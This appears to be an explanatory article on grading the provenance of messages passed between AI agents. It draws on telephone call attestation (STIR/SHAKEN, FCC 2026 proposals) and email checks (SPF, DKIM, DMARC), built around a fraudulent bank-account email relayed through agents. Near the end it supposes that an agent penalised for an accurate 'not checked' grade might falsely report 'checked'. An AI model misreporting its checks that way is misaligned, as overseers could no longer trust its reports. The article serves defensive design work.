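# Graded Provenance Claims Between AI Agents

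## What a graded provenance claim says

A provenance claim is a statement about where a message came from and how it reached the speaker. For example, a clerk who tells a colleague that a customer has moved house may add that the customer rang in person, or that a neighbour mentioned it. A graded provenance claim adds a grade, which is a level of assurance on a scale with stated criteria. An honest grade has a basis, which is the check or knowledge that justifies it. The clerk might have recognised the customer's voice, or rung back on the number in the file. Engineers have built such grades into telephone calls, email and logins for years. AI systems now need them too, because programs that run on language models pass information to one another and act on it, often with no person reading the messages.

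### How agents hand work to one another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It can search a mailbox, run code or make a payment, and it reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a multi-agent system as several language models with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. A model's context is the text it reads as it writes: its instructions, the messages so far and whatever its tools have returned. The guide concentrates on an arrangement in which a lead agent starts subagents and gives each of them one part of the job.

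Developers keep the contexts separate because a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates. A subagent does the long reading and returns only the result. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent needs to know about an order, and the order history is more than 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A separate lookup agent reads the whole history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, such as the order's status and purchase date. Anthropic states the general rule in its developer documentation that tool calls and intermediate results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent.

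The guide also warns that dividing agents by type of work creates a "telephone game" in which each handoff loses some fidelity. This is a practitioner's observation, and the guide gives no figure for the loss. Provenance seems especially likely to be lost because summaries are meant to keep what the next task needs, and "this came from an email that nobody has checked" is easy to mistake for unnecessary detail.

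A fuller record of the run may well exist. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on provenance in AI agents, lists what a run can leave behind, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents. An engineer can read that trace later, but the agent at the end of the chain has to act now, often with only the previous agent's text.

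### The bank-account message

Suppose a company lets three agents handle its supplier correspondence. An unsigned email arrives in the accounts mailbox. According to the email, a supplier's finance director has approved a new bank account, and future payments should go to the account number given. The inbox agent reads it and reports to a summarising agent: "Email received from the supplier: their finance director has approved a new bank account." The summarising agent shortens this to "Supplier's finance director approved new bank account" and lists it in a morning digest with forty other items. The payments agent reads the digest and has an invoice due that afternoon.

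Each agent in this chain shortened what it received, as it was meant to, and none obviously malfunctioned. But a report that the director had approved the account, which came from the kind of email fraudsters write, is now stated as fact. The payments agent cannot tell from the text whether anyone called the supplier, checked a signature or merely copied a sentence.

The originator of a piece of information is the person, system or document it first came from. In this example, the originator is whoever wrote the email, who may or may not work for the supplier. The inbox agent and the summarising agent are relays, which receive information and pass it on. The payments agent is the recipient, which has to decide what to do.

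The summarising agent passed on the content without its provenance claim or grade, which is called dropping. If the inbox agent had written "confirmed by the supplier's finance director", that would have been inflation, which means giving a higher grade than the basis supports. Deflation means giving a lower one. If the supplier had signed the email and the inbox agent had verified the signature, a digest line calling it an "unverified email" would deflate the grade. The payments agent would then hold back a legitimate payment, and staff who see enough of these false alarms learn to approve flagged payments without checking them.

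Dropping a grade can do the same damage as inflating it, because a recipient may well read an ungraded claim as established. Software can detect a missing grade, but to catch an inflated one, somebody has to compare it with the basis for the claim.

The basis is often cryptographic. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the account number produces a quite different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second text that yields the same string, so two parties can compare hashes to tell whether they hold the same text. A digital signature adds a pair of keys, one private and one public. The signer's software computes the signature from the message's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. To learn whose key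 it is, the recipient needs a certificate, in which an organisation the recipient already trusts signs a statement that the public key belongs to a particular name. A certificate is one kind of attestation, which is a statement, usually signed, in which a party vouches for something it says it knows or has checked. These methods don't establish who was at the keyboard. A thief who has the private key can produce valid signatures, and a certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's own check of the name.

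### Five questions inside one grade

"Verified" is a common word for a good grade, and it can mean at least five things: that the grader knows who originated the message, that nobody altered it on the way, that the originator had the authority to say it, that several apparent sources are independent, or that the content is true. Small changes to the bank-account email can make some of these true and others false.

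A fraudster might register a domain name one letter away from the supplier's and write from there. The email would arrive unaltered, but it would not come from the supplier. If the fraudster instead broke into the supplier's real mailbox, the email would pass a check on the sending domain, and a signature check too if the supplier's server signs emails automatically, even though no employee of the supplier wrote it. A sender can be identified at the level of domain, mailbox or person, and a useful grade specifies which level the check reached. The email also only reports what the finance director did, so even proof that a clerk at the supplier wrote it would leave the director's approval as hearsay.

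Even when the email is genuine and nobody intends fraud, the summarising agent may swap two digits of the account number. A hash would expose a change to the email itself, provided that the recipient has the original hash from a trustworthy source. It cannot be used to check the summary, because a summary never has the same hash as the text it condenses. Wang and colleagues' scheme includes a relation for this situation, *derive*, which holds when someone or something produced one text by transforming another. They note that it establishes lineage but not whether the transformation was correct. The claim "derived from a signed email" can therefore be accurate and still give the recipient little reason to trust the digits.

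Next, suppose a sales representative at the supplier writes the email and signs it with her own valid key. The recipient knows who she is and that her text is intact, but sales representatives ordinarily have no authority to redirect their employer's income. Security engineers have long treated identity, integrity and authority as separate matters. *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, part of a guide from the American research institute RAND, repeats a consultancy's list of principles for communication between agents, with separate entries for authentication (verifying identity), authorization (what an agent may do) and data integrity. The list concerns what software may do, but the same distinction applies to what a person may declare on a company's behalf. A person's authority to do so usually comes from a contract or a list of approved signatories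 outside the message, so the recipient can't establish it by inspecting the email.

A careful payments agent might look for a second source and find a note in the supplier database with the same new account number. But the inbox agent wrote that note the same morning, from the same email. Sources are independent only if they did not get the information from one another or from a shared origin, so these two are not independent. Unlike the other properties, independence belongs to a set of messages, so a relay cannot grade it from a single message. The rules on passing grades along determine how to count such sources.

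Finally, the director herself writes, with full authority and a valid signature, but mistakenly pastes in the number of an account that the supplier closed last year. Every provenance check passes, and the money still goes to the wrong place. Conversely, an unsigned email from an unfamiliar address may accurately report that a supplier has changed banks. To judge from a message's origin whether it is true, a recipient must also estimate how often people in that position are right about that kind of thing. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between influence and support. A tool's output can shape an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A trace that links the payment to the email explains why the agent paid, but not whether it should have.

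### Reporting a check and estimating a probability

Grades also differ in what would make them wrong. "Signature verified against the key on file" means that the inbox agent ran that check and it passed, and anyone with a reliable log can tell from this one case whether that is true. "90 per cent likely to come from the supplier" is a probability estimate. It may still have been a good one if the email turns out to be a forgery, since a grader who says 90 per cent expects to be wrong one time in ten.

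What one can test is the run of such estimates. A grader is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives, the claimed origin is correct in a share p of the messages with that grade:

P(origin is as claimed | grade = p) = p

If an agent grades 200 messages at 90 per cent, about 180 should come from the stated sender. If only 130 do, the agent inflates its grades, although no single message proves it. Calibration alone does not make a grade useful. If 95 of every 100 emails about new bank accounts are genuine, an agent that grades them all at 95 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not help to find the other five.

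Both kinds of claim have drawbacks for the payments agent. A report of a check leaves the interpretation to the recipient, which may not know how often a forged email passes a domain check. A probability already includes that interpretation, but it combines the evidence into one number, so agents downstream can't recover the separate pieces. Estimating it also depends on feedback that comes late, if at all, since the company may learn that an email was forged only when the real supplier asks about a missing payment. Fraudsters also change their methods, so last year's frequencies may mislead. If a relay has checked nothing, "not checked" is exact, while "60 per cent" is only an opinion. A message can include both kinds of claim, but a phrase like "high confidence" is ambiguous, because one agent may write it as an estimate and the next may read it as the report of a check.

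The reliability of a reported check depends on the record behind it, and Wang and colleagues classify provenance records by how they are produced. *Instrumented* records come from the software that runs the agent, as when it logs that the agent called a signature-checking tool and what the tool returned. *Inferred* records are judgments, made afterwards by a model or a person, that one thing depended on another. *Declared* records, the weakest, are the agent's own reports, such as a citation it generates. Wang and colleagues also class an agent's written reasoning as declared when someone uses it to show what the agent relied on, because a model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. Under this classification, the inbox agent's sentence "I verified the signature" is a declaration until someone finds the matching tool call in the log.

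The log can also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that are only logged from traces that are tamper-evident or attested, and the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed contain no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. That may be tolerable inside one company. But when the inbox agent belongs to one firm and the payments agent to another, accepting a claim as "right against the record" requires trusting whoever keeps the record.

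### One level, a probability or several ratings

The simplest scale is a set of ranked levels. Until 2017, the digital-identity guideline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a single Level of Assurance for logins, so a service could treat a level 4 login as more trustworthy than a level 2 login. Telephone carriers grade calls in a similar way, with attestation levels A, B and C. Richer and Johansson (2018) propose a more detailed scheme in *Vectors of Trust*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, but acknowledge that a single number is trivial for a recipient to process and compare. A payments agent could follow a one-line rule, such as refusing any change of bank details below level 3. A single level is also more likely to be kept in a summary than a paragraph of caveats.

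A single level hides the reason it was assigned. Richer and Johansson give the example of a whistle-blower who holds an anonymous account with a very strong credential. The account gets a low level because nobody has proved who the person is, and the level doesn't show how strong the credential is. They add that organisations define their levels differently, so one group's level 2 may not be comparable with another's. In the bank-account example, a signed email from the sales representative and an unsigned one from the director might both land in the middle of a four-step scale. The payments agent should respond to the first by asking who may change bank details, and to the second by having someone ring the director, but it can't tell from a bare "2" which check is needed. A probability has finer steps and can be used in calculations, but it hides the reason just as thoroughly.

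Intelligence services have used a two-part rating since the Second World War, when the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed what is now called the Admiralty code. NATO doctrine uses it. An officer rates the reliability of the source with a letter and the credibility of the information with a digit, and is supposed to judge each independently.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
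|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible (in older wording, confirmed by other sources) |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A report marked A3 comes from a completely reliable source and is possibly true. Unlike a single level, the code can express the case of the mistaken director, who is a good source with doubtful content. The grades F and 6 are also useful because they distinguish "nobody can judge this" from "this is bad". But the code depends on the officer knowing who the source is. A grader would give the unsigned email a B when rating the supplier, whose invoices have always been correct, but an F when rating an unknown person using the supplier's name. A fraudster can exploit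 the difference between those ratings, and the code has no third field to record whether anyone checked that the email came from the supplier.

Asking for two separate ratings does not guarantee two separate judgements. Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 that raters mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, as if they had made a single judgement. Readers also have trouble using the ratings. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains reports with different codes and asked which of two camps was likelier to come under attack. Samet also asked them to put a probability on each code. In a third of the cases, a captain's two answers conflicted or did not settle the order of the codes. An agent that fills in two fields may well give matching ratings too, unless each field has its own basis.

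Vectors of Trust goes further in splitting the grade. It applies to logins in which one service, the identity provider, vouches for a user to another. Richer and Johansson define four components:

- P, identity proofing: how thoroughly someone checked that the account belongs to a particular real person
- C, credential usage: what the user logged in with, and so how easily a thief could steal or fake it
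- M, credential management: how the provider issues, replaces and revokes credentials
- A, assertion presentation: how well the provider's statement resists forgery and leaks on its way to the recipient

A vector joins its values with full stops. In the standard's default definitions, "P1.Cc.Ab" means that the user's details are self-asserted but consistent over time, that the user logged in with a shared secret such as a password, and that a signed statement travelled through the user's browser. The M component is missing, so the vector makes no claim about it, and the recipient may not assume a default. A missing P does not imply that nobody checked the user's identity, since the provider may have checked it fully and left the result out to protect privacy. If nobody did any proofing, the provider can say so with P0. Agents need the same distinction between an origin that was not checked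 and one whose grade is missing. "Origin not checked" is itself a grade, whereas a digest line without any grade is a case of dropping, and the payments agent should not guess what the grade was.

The standard also restricts how values can be compared. Digits suit components with a natural order and letters suit the rest, but a recipient that does not know the scheme behind a vector must not assume that "2" is better than "1", or even that it meets all the requirements of "1". Every vector therefore comes with a web address that identifies its trust framework, the document that defines the values, and a recipient should reject vectors from frameworks it cannot interpret. The components must also stay individually available and not be combined into one value.

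For this to work, somebody has to write the framework and every recipient has to understand it. IANA, the body that maintains the internet's code registries, keeps the official list of components, *Vectors of Trust (VoT)* (2018). The list contains the original four and shows no change since October 2018. This hints at little demand for more shared categories, although it doesn't measure use, since a framework can define its own values without registering them. Proofing and the two credential components concern who is logging in, and assertion presentation concerns how the provider's statement reaches the recipient. None of them covers whether a user has authority to change a bank account, or whether what the user then says is true. A vector for the bank-account email would need its own components, perhaps "sender: not checked; wording: summarised twice; authority: not checked", with no claim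 about independence or truth.

The payments agent must eventually reduce the ratings to a single decision, because it either pays or does not. Richer and Johansson expect some frameworks to publish a mapping from sets of vector values to plain levels, for recipients that need nothing finer. It seems right for agents to leave this reduction to the recipient as well. The relays pass on the separate ratings, and the recipient applies a rule that suits the sum at stake. If a summarising agent combines the ratings earlier, it saves a few tokens, but the payments agent cannot recover the lost detail from the summary.

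## Telephone calls: grading by what the signer knows about the caller

Callers can make a number other than their own appear on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. Businesses do this legitimately to show their main number on calls from an employee's line, but fraudsters do it to pose as a bank or a government office. The US telephone industry developed STIR/SHAKEN to make such impersonation harder. A telephone company signs a statement about a call and grades how much it knows about the caller as A, B or C. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is the Internet Engineering Task Force group that wrote the protocols, and SHAKEN is the specification for how telephone companies use them.

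The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US telephone companies and, with some exemptions, requires them to use the system wherever their networks run on internet technology. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, released in May 2026, collects evidence that companies often grade calls too high and proposes stricter rules. It records in unusual detail how a grading scheme can go wrong in daily use.

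### How a call gets its level

Before a company can sign calls, it needs a certificate for its public key. It first obtains a permit, formally a Service Provider Code token, from an administrator that applies the rules of an industry board. With the permit it can get a certificate from any of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, and the company must show its permit again to get a new one. A call then goes through these steps:

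1. The customer dials. The originating provider, which is the company that puts the call onto the internet-based network, chooses a level.
2. The originating provider creates a small token called a PASSporT, which contains its own name, the caller's number and the level. It signs the token with its private key.
3. It attaches the token to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key.
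4. Intermediate providers, which carry calls between other companies, pass the token along.
5. The terminating provider, which serves the person receiving the call, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Its software can then use the level, with other evidence, to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The caller is the originator, but the first relay signs the call and states what it knows about the caller. That relay alone is responsible for the level. The STI-GA, the industry board, says in its *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026) that the certificate issuers neither know nor control the level on any call. A company may hire another firm to sign, but the FCC requires the company to choose the level itself and use its own certificate.

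The levels depend on three criteria, which the industry's technical standard sets out:

| The signing provider | A (full) | B (partial) | C (gateway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based network | yes | yes | not required |
| has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify the customer | yes | yes | no |
| has verified that the customer is associated with the number shown | yes | no | no |

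A provider must give a C when it has no relationship with the caller, such as when it receives a call from abroad at a gateway. The standard also permits a C when a provider can't meet the criteria for A or B. But guidance from the industry board lists a C from an originating provider as an example of an improper level, and the FCC asks whether to make that a rule. The recipient of a C therefore can't be sure whether the signer only passed the call on or took it from a customer it failed to identify.

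None of the criteria concerns what the caller wants. Suppose the fraudster in the bank-account example telephones the company instead of writing. He rents a number, shows the provider his real identity papers, and then tells the accounts department that the supplier has changed banks. The provider knows its customer and assigned the number itself, so A is the correct level for his call, even though the call is fraudulent. A call from the supplier's real finance director on a foreign network might get a C. The FCC explains that a B or a C means the signer knows too little to rule out spoofing, not that the caller spoofed the number.

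Investigators also use the signature for traceback, in which they follow a suspicious call back from company to company to its source. The STI-GA regards this as the purpose of the whole system, because the signature identifies the company that let the call in so that the authorities can act against it. Even a false A helps, because it still names the company that gave it. Where part of the route is unsigned, investigators rely on each company to tell them where it got the call. US rules give companies 24 hours to reply, and in November 2026 the regulator cut off eight that had ignored several requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

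### The evidence of inflation

In the best-known case, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried an AI-generated imitation of the voice of Joe Biden, then president. Lingo had relied on its customer's own certification and had not verified that the customer was entitled to the numbers.

One case can't show how common inflation is. For that, the FCC relies mostly on figures that companies and trade groups submitted. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, reported that 93.4 per cent of robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers carries an A, as do 48 per cent of illegal calls. Neither figure measures inflation directly, because an A on an illegal call is accurate if the caller holds the displayed number and the provider has checked this. The first figure also covers only the most prolific robocall signers, so it can't represent telephone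 companies in general.

The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Every A was wrong, since the caller had no right to the number, but a B might have been correct, because a provider that gives a B does not claim to have verified the number. The share of calls with a false A is therefore at most the combined figure, and could be much lower.

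Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for telephone companies, supplied the cleanest evidence. It found that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to around 8 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers, while carriers outside the top tier gave one to 57 per cent. No customer can have a right to an invalid number, so practically all of these grades must be inflated. The figures come from the company's internal data and don't show what share of all calls has a false A. They do indicate that inflation extends beyond a few disreputable firms, though it is much worse among smaller ones.

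A terminating provider would most like to know how many of the A-level calls it receives are illegal, and none of these figures answers that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of all calls are illegal and that 60 per cent of lawful calls get an A. Of 10,000 calls, 500 are illegal, and if Numeracle's 48 per cent is right, 240 of those have an A. So do 5,700 of the 9,500 lawful calls. The share of illegal calls among those with an A is then

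240 / (240 + 5,700) ≈ 4 per cent

An A would lower the chance that a call is illegal only from 5 per cent to 4. If lawful calls got an A as often as illegal ones, 48 per cent of the time, the level would give no information about legality. The signers could still have graded honestly, since the criteria don't concern legality, but the level would be a poor reason to let a call through.

### Why signers get the level wrong

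Within two paragraphs, the FCC gives first a lack of specific rules on how to satisfy the criteria, and then bad actors among the providers, as the main cause. Clearer criteria help companies that want to grade correctly but do little about those that don't.

The criteria are loose because the technical standard lets each provider set its own policy on what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number. The standard also states that a provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous it has been, but reputation is a weak check if the people who receive the calls seldom know which company signed them.

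Even a conscientious signer may not know whether a caller has the right to use a number. A business can get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which signs the calls but has no record of who holds the numbers. Under the ordinary reading of the standards, the signer should then give a B. A customer who wants an A has to prove its right to the number in some other way, and companies disagree about what proof is enough; Lingo, for example, accepted a general assurance.

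Resellers widen the gap because they buy telephone service wholesale and sell it on, sometimes to other resellers, so several companies may stand between the signer and the person speaking. The trade association INCOMPAS (2026) defends the practice, citing an industry account of resellers that serve niche markets such as particular age groups, rural areas or insurance call centres. But in the standards "customer" can mean a reseller, so a signer can meet the criterion by knowing its customer without knowing who is calling. A recipient who takes the level as a statement about the caller is then misled.

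Money also influences the choice of level. Callers pay the originating provider, while a false A mostly harms other companies' customers. Companies further along the route also earn money from traffic. In comments to the regulator, 49 State Attorneys General (2026) cite a lawsuit alleging that one company sent a scam warning to a provider whose calls it received, and demanded $10,000 from that provider the same day. The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet-calling companies, replies that the regulator has no evidence that the pursuit of revenue stops providers from vetting the companies they deal with.

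ZipDX, a conferencing company that often comments on robocall rules, gave the FCC evidence that a provider may have an incentive to grade its calls too high, to make them look trustworthy, or too low, so that they pass with less scrutiny. A low grade probably attracts less scrutiny because a C presents the signer as a mere gateway, so suspicion falls on someone earlier in the call's path.

Deflation can also hurt honest callers. Convo runs a video relay service, in which an interpreter places calls for deaf people who use sign language. Convo's telephone provider told the company that its users' calls would get a C, and Convo fears that other companies will block them or mark them as spam. Convo says it is not eligible for a permit to sign calls, so it can't fix this itself.

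The FCC also suspects that some providers may be charging for better attestation. A provider might tell a customer to buy an extra product to get a better level, or threaten to lower the level if the customer refuses. The agency asks whether anyone has evidence of such arrangements and whether they are widespread.

### Calls that lose their token

The token can travel only on networks that use internet technology. Many calls still cross older equipment, which drops the token. A later company that converts the call back to internet form can sign it again, but because it did not originate the call, it can honestly give only a C. A call that started with a well-founded A may therefore arrive with a C or with no level at all. Under current rules, only the first intermediate provider has to sign an unsigned call, and a second stretch of old equipment removes the new token as well.

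TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that the share of calls in the United States that still had a signature when they reached their destination fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025. It attributes the fall at least partly to routing over older networks. A group of trade associations led by ACA International alleges that scammers choose such routes deliberately to remove the signature. The routing may also be innocent, because companies commonly send calls by the cheapest route, whatever technology it uses. The data don't show how much each practice contributes to the fall.

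The loss slows traceback. ZipDX reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65 per cent of tracebacks. The FCC notes that this suggests the remaining 35 per cent were unsigned. Investigators have to reconstruct the route of an unsigned call by asking one company after another.

### The 2026 proposals and the objections

The FCC proposes to write the three levels into its own rules and to list what counts as proof that a customer may use a number. A provider could give an A if it assigned the customer's number itself. It could also accept a delegate certificate, in which the company that assigned the number cryptographically vouches for the customer's right to use it. A general promise to use only legitimate numbers would no longer be enough. The agency leaves open whether a contract that lists the specific numbers should count. DCUC (2026), a credit-union association,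 joined other financial trade groups in asking for stricter requirements for both A and B. Delegate certificates are still uncommon, and the Voice on the Net Coalition points out that some companies don't offer them.

The proposal also defines an improper attestation as any level that does not conform to the technical standard and the FCC's rules, including one "inconsistent with the information the voice service provider has, or is required to have". Without the words "or is required to have", a provider could avoid blame by never asking who its customers are. The definition covers grades that are too low as well as too high, and the FCC would forbid providers from willfully giving either. The STI-GA already uses nearly the same definition, but without the reference to the FCC's rules. It objects that carriers should not have to interpret the FCC's entire rulebook every time a customer makes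 a call.

When a call comes through a reseller, the FCC would have the company that directly serves the caller choose the level, even if that company owns no network. The originating provider would then sign the call with that level. This lets the company that knows the caller best choose the grade, but a different company may have to sign it. The FCC asks whether an originating provider might have to sign an A without knowing anything about the caller's right to the number. Alternatively, the reseller could get its own certificate. The Voice on the Net Coalition favours letting such companies sign for themselves, because they assign the numbers and see the calling patterns. That seems better, since the company that signs the grade would also have the evidence for it. This arrangement is harder with several layers of resale, where the company that serves the caller may have no direct dealings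 with the one that puts the call on the network.

The sharpest dispute is over which companies may sign calls. To get a permit, a company needs a revenue form on file, an identifying company code and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where providers describe how they fight illegal calls. According to the State Attorneys General, nobody vets the applicant at any of these steps. They quote a US senator's complaint that companies had submitted blank documents and even menus as their plans. The FCC wants the industry board, the STI-GA, to check applicants properly and reject those that seem unlikely to comply. The STI-GA answers that the FCC should vet the entries in its own database, and that a board made up of telephone companies would risk antitrust claims if it judged which competitors were trustworthy. For now, the board relies on database entries that the FCC accepts without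 checking, and terminating providers rely on the board.

The two bodies also disagree about past enforcement. The FCC wrote that the board had never permanently revoked a permit on its own initiative, except when companies failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. The STI-GA calls this inaccurate and lists eight investigations that began with complaints from state attorneys general. One company lost its permit permanently, another lost its own after a suspension and action by the regulator, and six corrected their grading. Even by the board's account, eight cases is very few for a system with as much inflation as the Transaction Network Services figures suggest.

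The Voice on the Net Coalition argues that the whole approach is disproportionate. It cites the notice's figures, which show that 45 providers, or 0.4 per cent of the 10,872 in the database, account for 90 per cent of illegal calls, so the regulator could simply investigate and remove those 45. This is a good reason to enforce the existing rules first, but removed companies tend to come back. The State Attorneys General describe a man whom a court had barred from the robocall business. He set up at least two more companies, with his stepfather, a home inspector, as chief executive on paper, and found providers willing to carry his calls.

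To address lost tokens, the FCC would forbid companies from deliberately choosing an older route when an internet route is available. It would also require every intermediate provider in the country to sign unsigned calls that arrive from older equipment, and to block unsigned calls that arrive in internet form, except emergency and other public-safety calls. The Voice on the Net Coalition wants any blocking to wait until the old networks are gone, because lawful calls also cross them. The agency also sees a risk that dishonest providers would respond by connecting only through old equipment, where the blocking rule does not apply.

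Better grades also require more information about callers. The proposal would tie levels A and B to the regulator's customer-identification rules. In a separate proceeding, the regulator is considering tightening those rules so that companies would have to record a name, a physical address, a government identification number and a second telephone number for every new or renewing customer. Bode (2026) reported in Techdirt, a technology site, that 16 groups oppose that plan on privacy grounds. Under the tighter rules, callers with good reasons to stay anonymous would have trouble getting a high level or even getting a telephone.

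All of this was still only proposed in the autumn. Replies to the first round of comments were arriving on 8 September 2026, and by early December the regulator appears to have issued no final order on attestation. On 19 November it did vote to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US telephone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet-calling companies will also need new certifications before they can get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). These rules may keep some bad actors from getting numbers, but they don't change what an A requires. A September proposal to score providers on how well they tackle illegal robocalls might eventually give the standard's reliance on reputation a firmer basis (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

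### What suits AI agents

The most useful idea for agents is that a signer grades only its own knowledge and signs the grade. In the bank-account example, the inbox agent has evidence that an unsigned email arrived from outside but has checked nothing about the sender, so its accurate grade is something like a C. The summarising agent has even less information, so it has no basis for a higher grade. If each agent signs its grade, the company can later find out which one changed "unsigned email" to "approved".

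Lingo's mistake is also easy to repeat with agents. A developer might tell the payments agent that everything in the morning digest comes from verified suppliers. That general promise gives the agent no basis for grading any particular message. A similar dispute to the one over permits arises when the payments agent assumes that the inbox agent vetted the sender and the inbox agent assumes that the mail server did.

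The regulator's definition of an improper level needs more care, because under it a provider can be at fault for a level that matches what it knows, if it was required to know more. If the inbox agent was told to check signatures and skipped the check, "not checked" is an accurate grade, even though the agent failed to do its job. Developers who penalise the grade instead of the omission give the agent a reason to falsely write "checked" next time. It is safer to record the skipped check separately and not penalise the accurate grade.

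Signing is easier for telephone companies in one respect, because the number they sign stays the same from end to end. Agents rewrite what they pass on, so a signed token sent with a summary of an email would cover the original email but not the summary. The three letter grades also don't cover whether the sender has the authority to change a bank account.

The incentives also differ. Email senders don't pay the inbox agent, so it has no revenue to protect, although its training may have rewarded confident answers. A telephone company that grades dishonestly can lose its permit and its business, but any penalty for an agent's dishonest grading has to fall on its operator or be applied through its training.

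Dropping should be easier to prevent among agents than among telephone companies. Old telephone equipment can't carry the token, but any channel that carries a digest can carry a grade with it, and the developer only has to require one. Traceback is also simple while one company runs all three agents and keeps their logs. Once the inbox agent belongs to another firm, the payments company needs that firm to be obliged to answer when someone asks where a message came from. The telephone regulator had to impose the same obligation by rule.

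## Email: recording which checks passed at each server

Mail servers record the result of each check separately, whereas a telephone company reduces what it knows about a caller to one letter. The server that receives an email can run three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and it writes each result into the message under the name of the check. A program that reads the message later can see, for example, that the signature failed although the sending server was on the approved list. Email engineers have also spent years working on how to preserve a grade when an honest relay changes the text, a problem that agents share.

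### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

An email has two sender addresses. Readers see the From address. Servers exchange the return address before the message itself and report failed deliveries to it. A sender can write anything in either address, so each check compares the message with a record a domain's owner has published in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names.

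With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of supplier.example publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on that domain's list. SPF does not check the message text or the From address.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the supplier's server hashes the body, signs the hash together with selected headers such as From and Subject, and attaches the signature as another header. The receiving server fetches the public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. A pass means that a holder of the domain's key signed the message and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signing domain can differ from the one in the From address, as when a newsletter company signs its customers' mail with its own key.

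A message can therefore pass both checks and still show the reader a false From address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) addresses this by passing only if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the From address. The domain's owner also publishes a policy to ask receivers to take no action on messages that fail, quarantine them or reject them. DMARC was widely used long before it became a formal standard. In May 2026, a specification on the IETF's standards track replaced the older informational one (van de Meer, 2026, *RFC 9989 löst RFC 7489 ab*).

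All three checks identify domains, so a fraudster with a lookalike domain can publish his own server list, sign with his own key and pass every one.

### The result values

RFC 8601, the IETF standard for reporting these results, defines a header called Authentication-Results. It begins with the name of the server that ran the checks, followed by each method, its result and the domain examined. For the unsigned bank-account email, the company's server might add this:

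```
Authentication-Results: mx.company.example;
  spf=softfail smtp.mailfrom=supplier.example;
  dkim=none;
  dmarc=fail header.from=supplier.example
```

The sending machine was probably not one of the supplier's, the message had no signature, and so nothing supported the From address. The email could still reach the mailbox if the supplier's DMARC policy asks receivers to take no action. The standard defines these values for SPF and DKIM:

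| Value | SPF | DKIM |
|---|---|---|
| pass | the domain's list permits the sending machine | a signature verified |
| fail | the list rules the machine out | there was a signature, but it did not verify |
| softfail | the machine is probably not permitted | not used |
| neutral | the domain's owner takes no position on the machine | the server could not process the signature, for instance because of a syntax error |
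| policy | the receiver applied a rule of its own | the receiver does not accept some aspect of the signature |
| none | the server found no list to check | the message had no signature |
| temperror | a passing fault, such as an unanswered DNS query, prevented the check | the same |
| permerror | a lasting fault, such as an unreadable list, prevented the check | a lasting fault, such as a missing required field, prevented the check |

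The results "none", "fail" and "temperror" call for different responses, so a relay loses useful information if it reports them all as "not verified". With dkim=none, the message had no signature to check, which is normal for a supplier that never signs and odd for one that always does. With dkim=fail, the signature did not match the message, perhaps because somebody forged it or because a server on the way reformatted the text. A temperror calls for running the check again, since the same message may pass ten minutes later. If the inbox agent reports a temperror as a failure, a DNS outage makes the supplier's genuine mail look forged. If it reports "no signature" instead, the payments agent may conclude that the supplier has stopped signing.

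A receiver may still treat some of these results alike. Under the DKIM rules, receivers should treat a message with a failed signature no worse than an unsigned one. A forger can delete a signature that doesn't verify, so a harsher rule would mostly hurt honest senders whose mail had changed in transit. But anyone trying to find out why the supplier's mail keeps failing needs the exact result.

The standard also lets a server that ran no checks report this by writing its own name followed by a bare "none". This differs from dkim=none, which means the server looked for a DKIM signature and found none. If a header lists SPF and omits DKIM, the reader can't tell whether the server checked for a signature. Vectors of Trust makes the same distinction between a P0 and a missing P.

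### Removing forged results

The Authentication-Results header is unsigned text, and a sender can write one too. The fraudster could add one to his email before sending it, with the name mx.company.example and the result dkim=pass. If the company's server then added its own header without removing his, the message would contain two sets of results under the company's name, and a program might read the wrong one.

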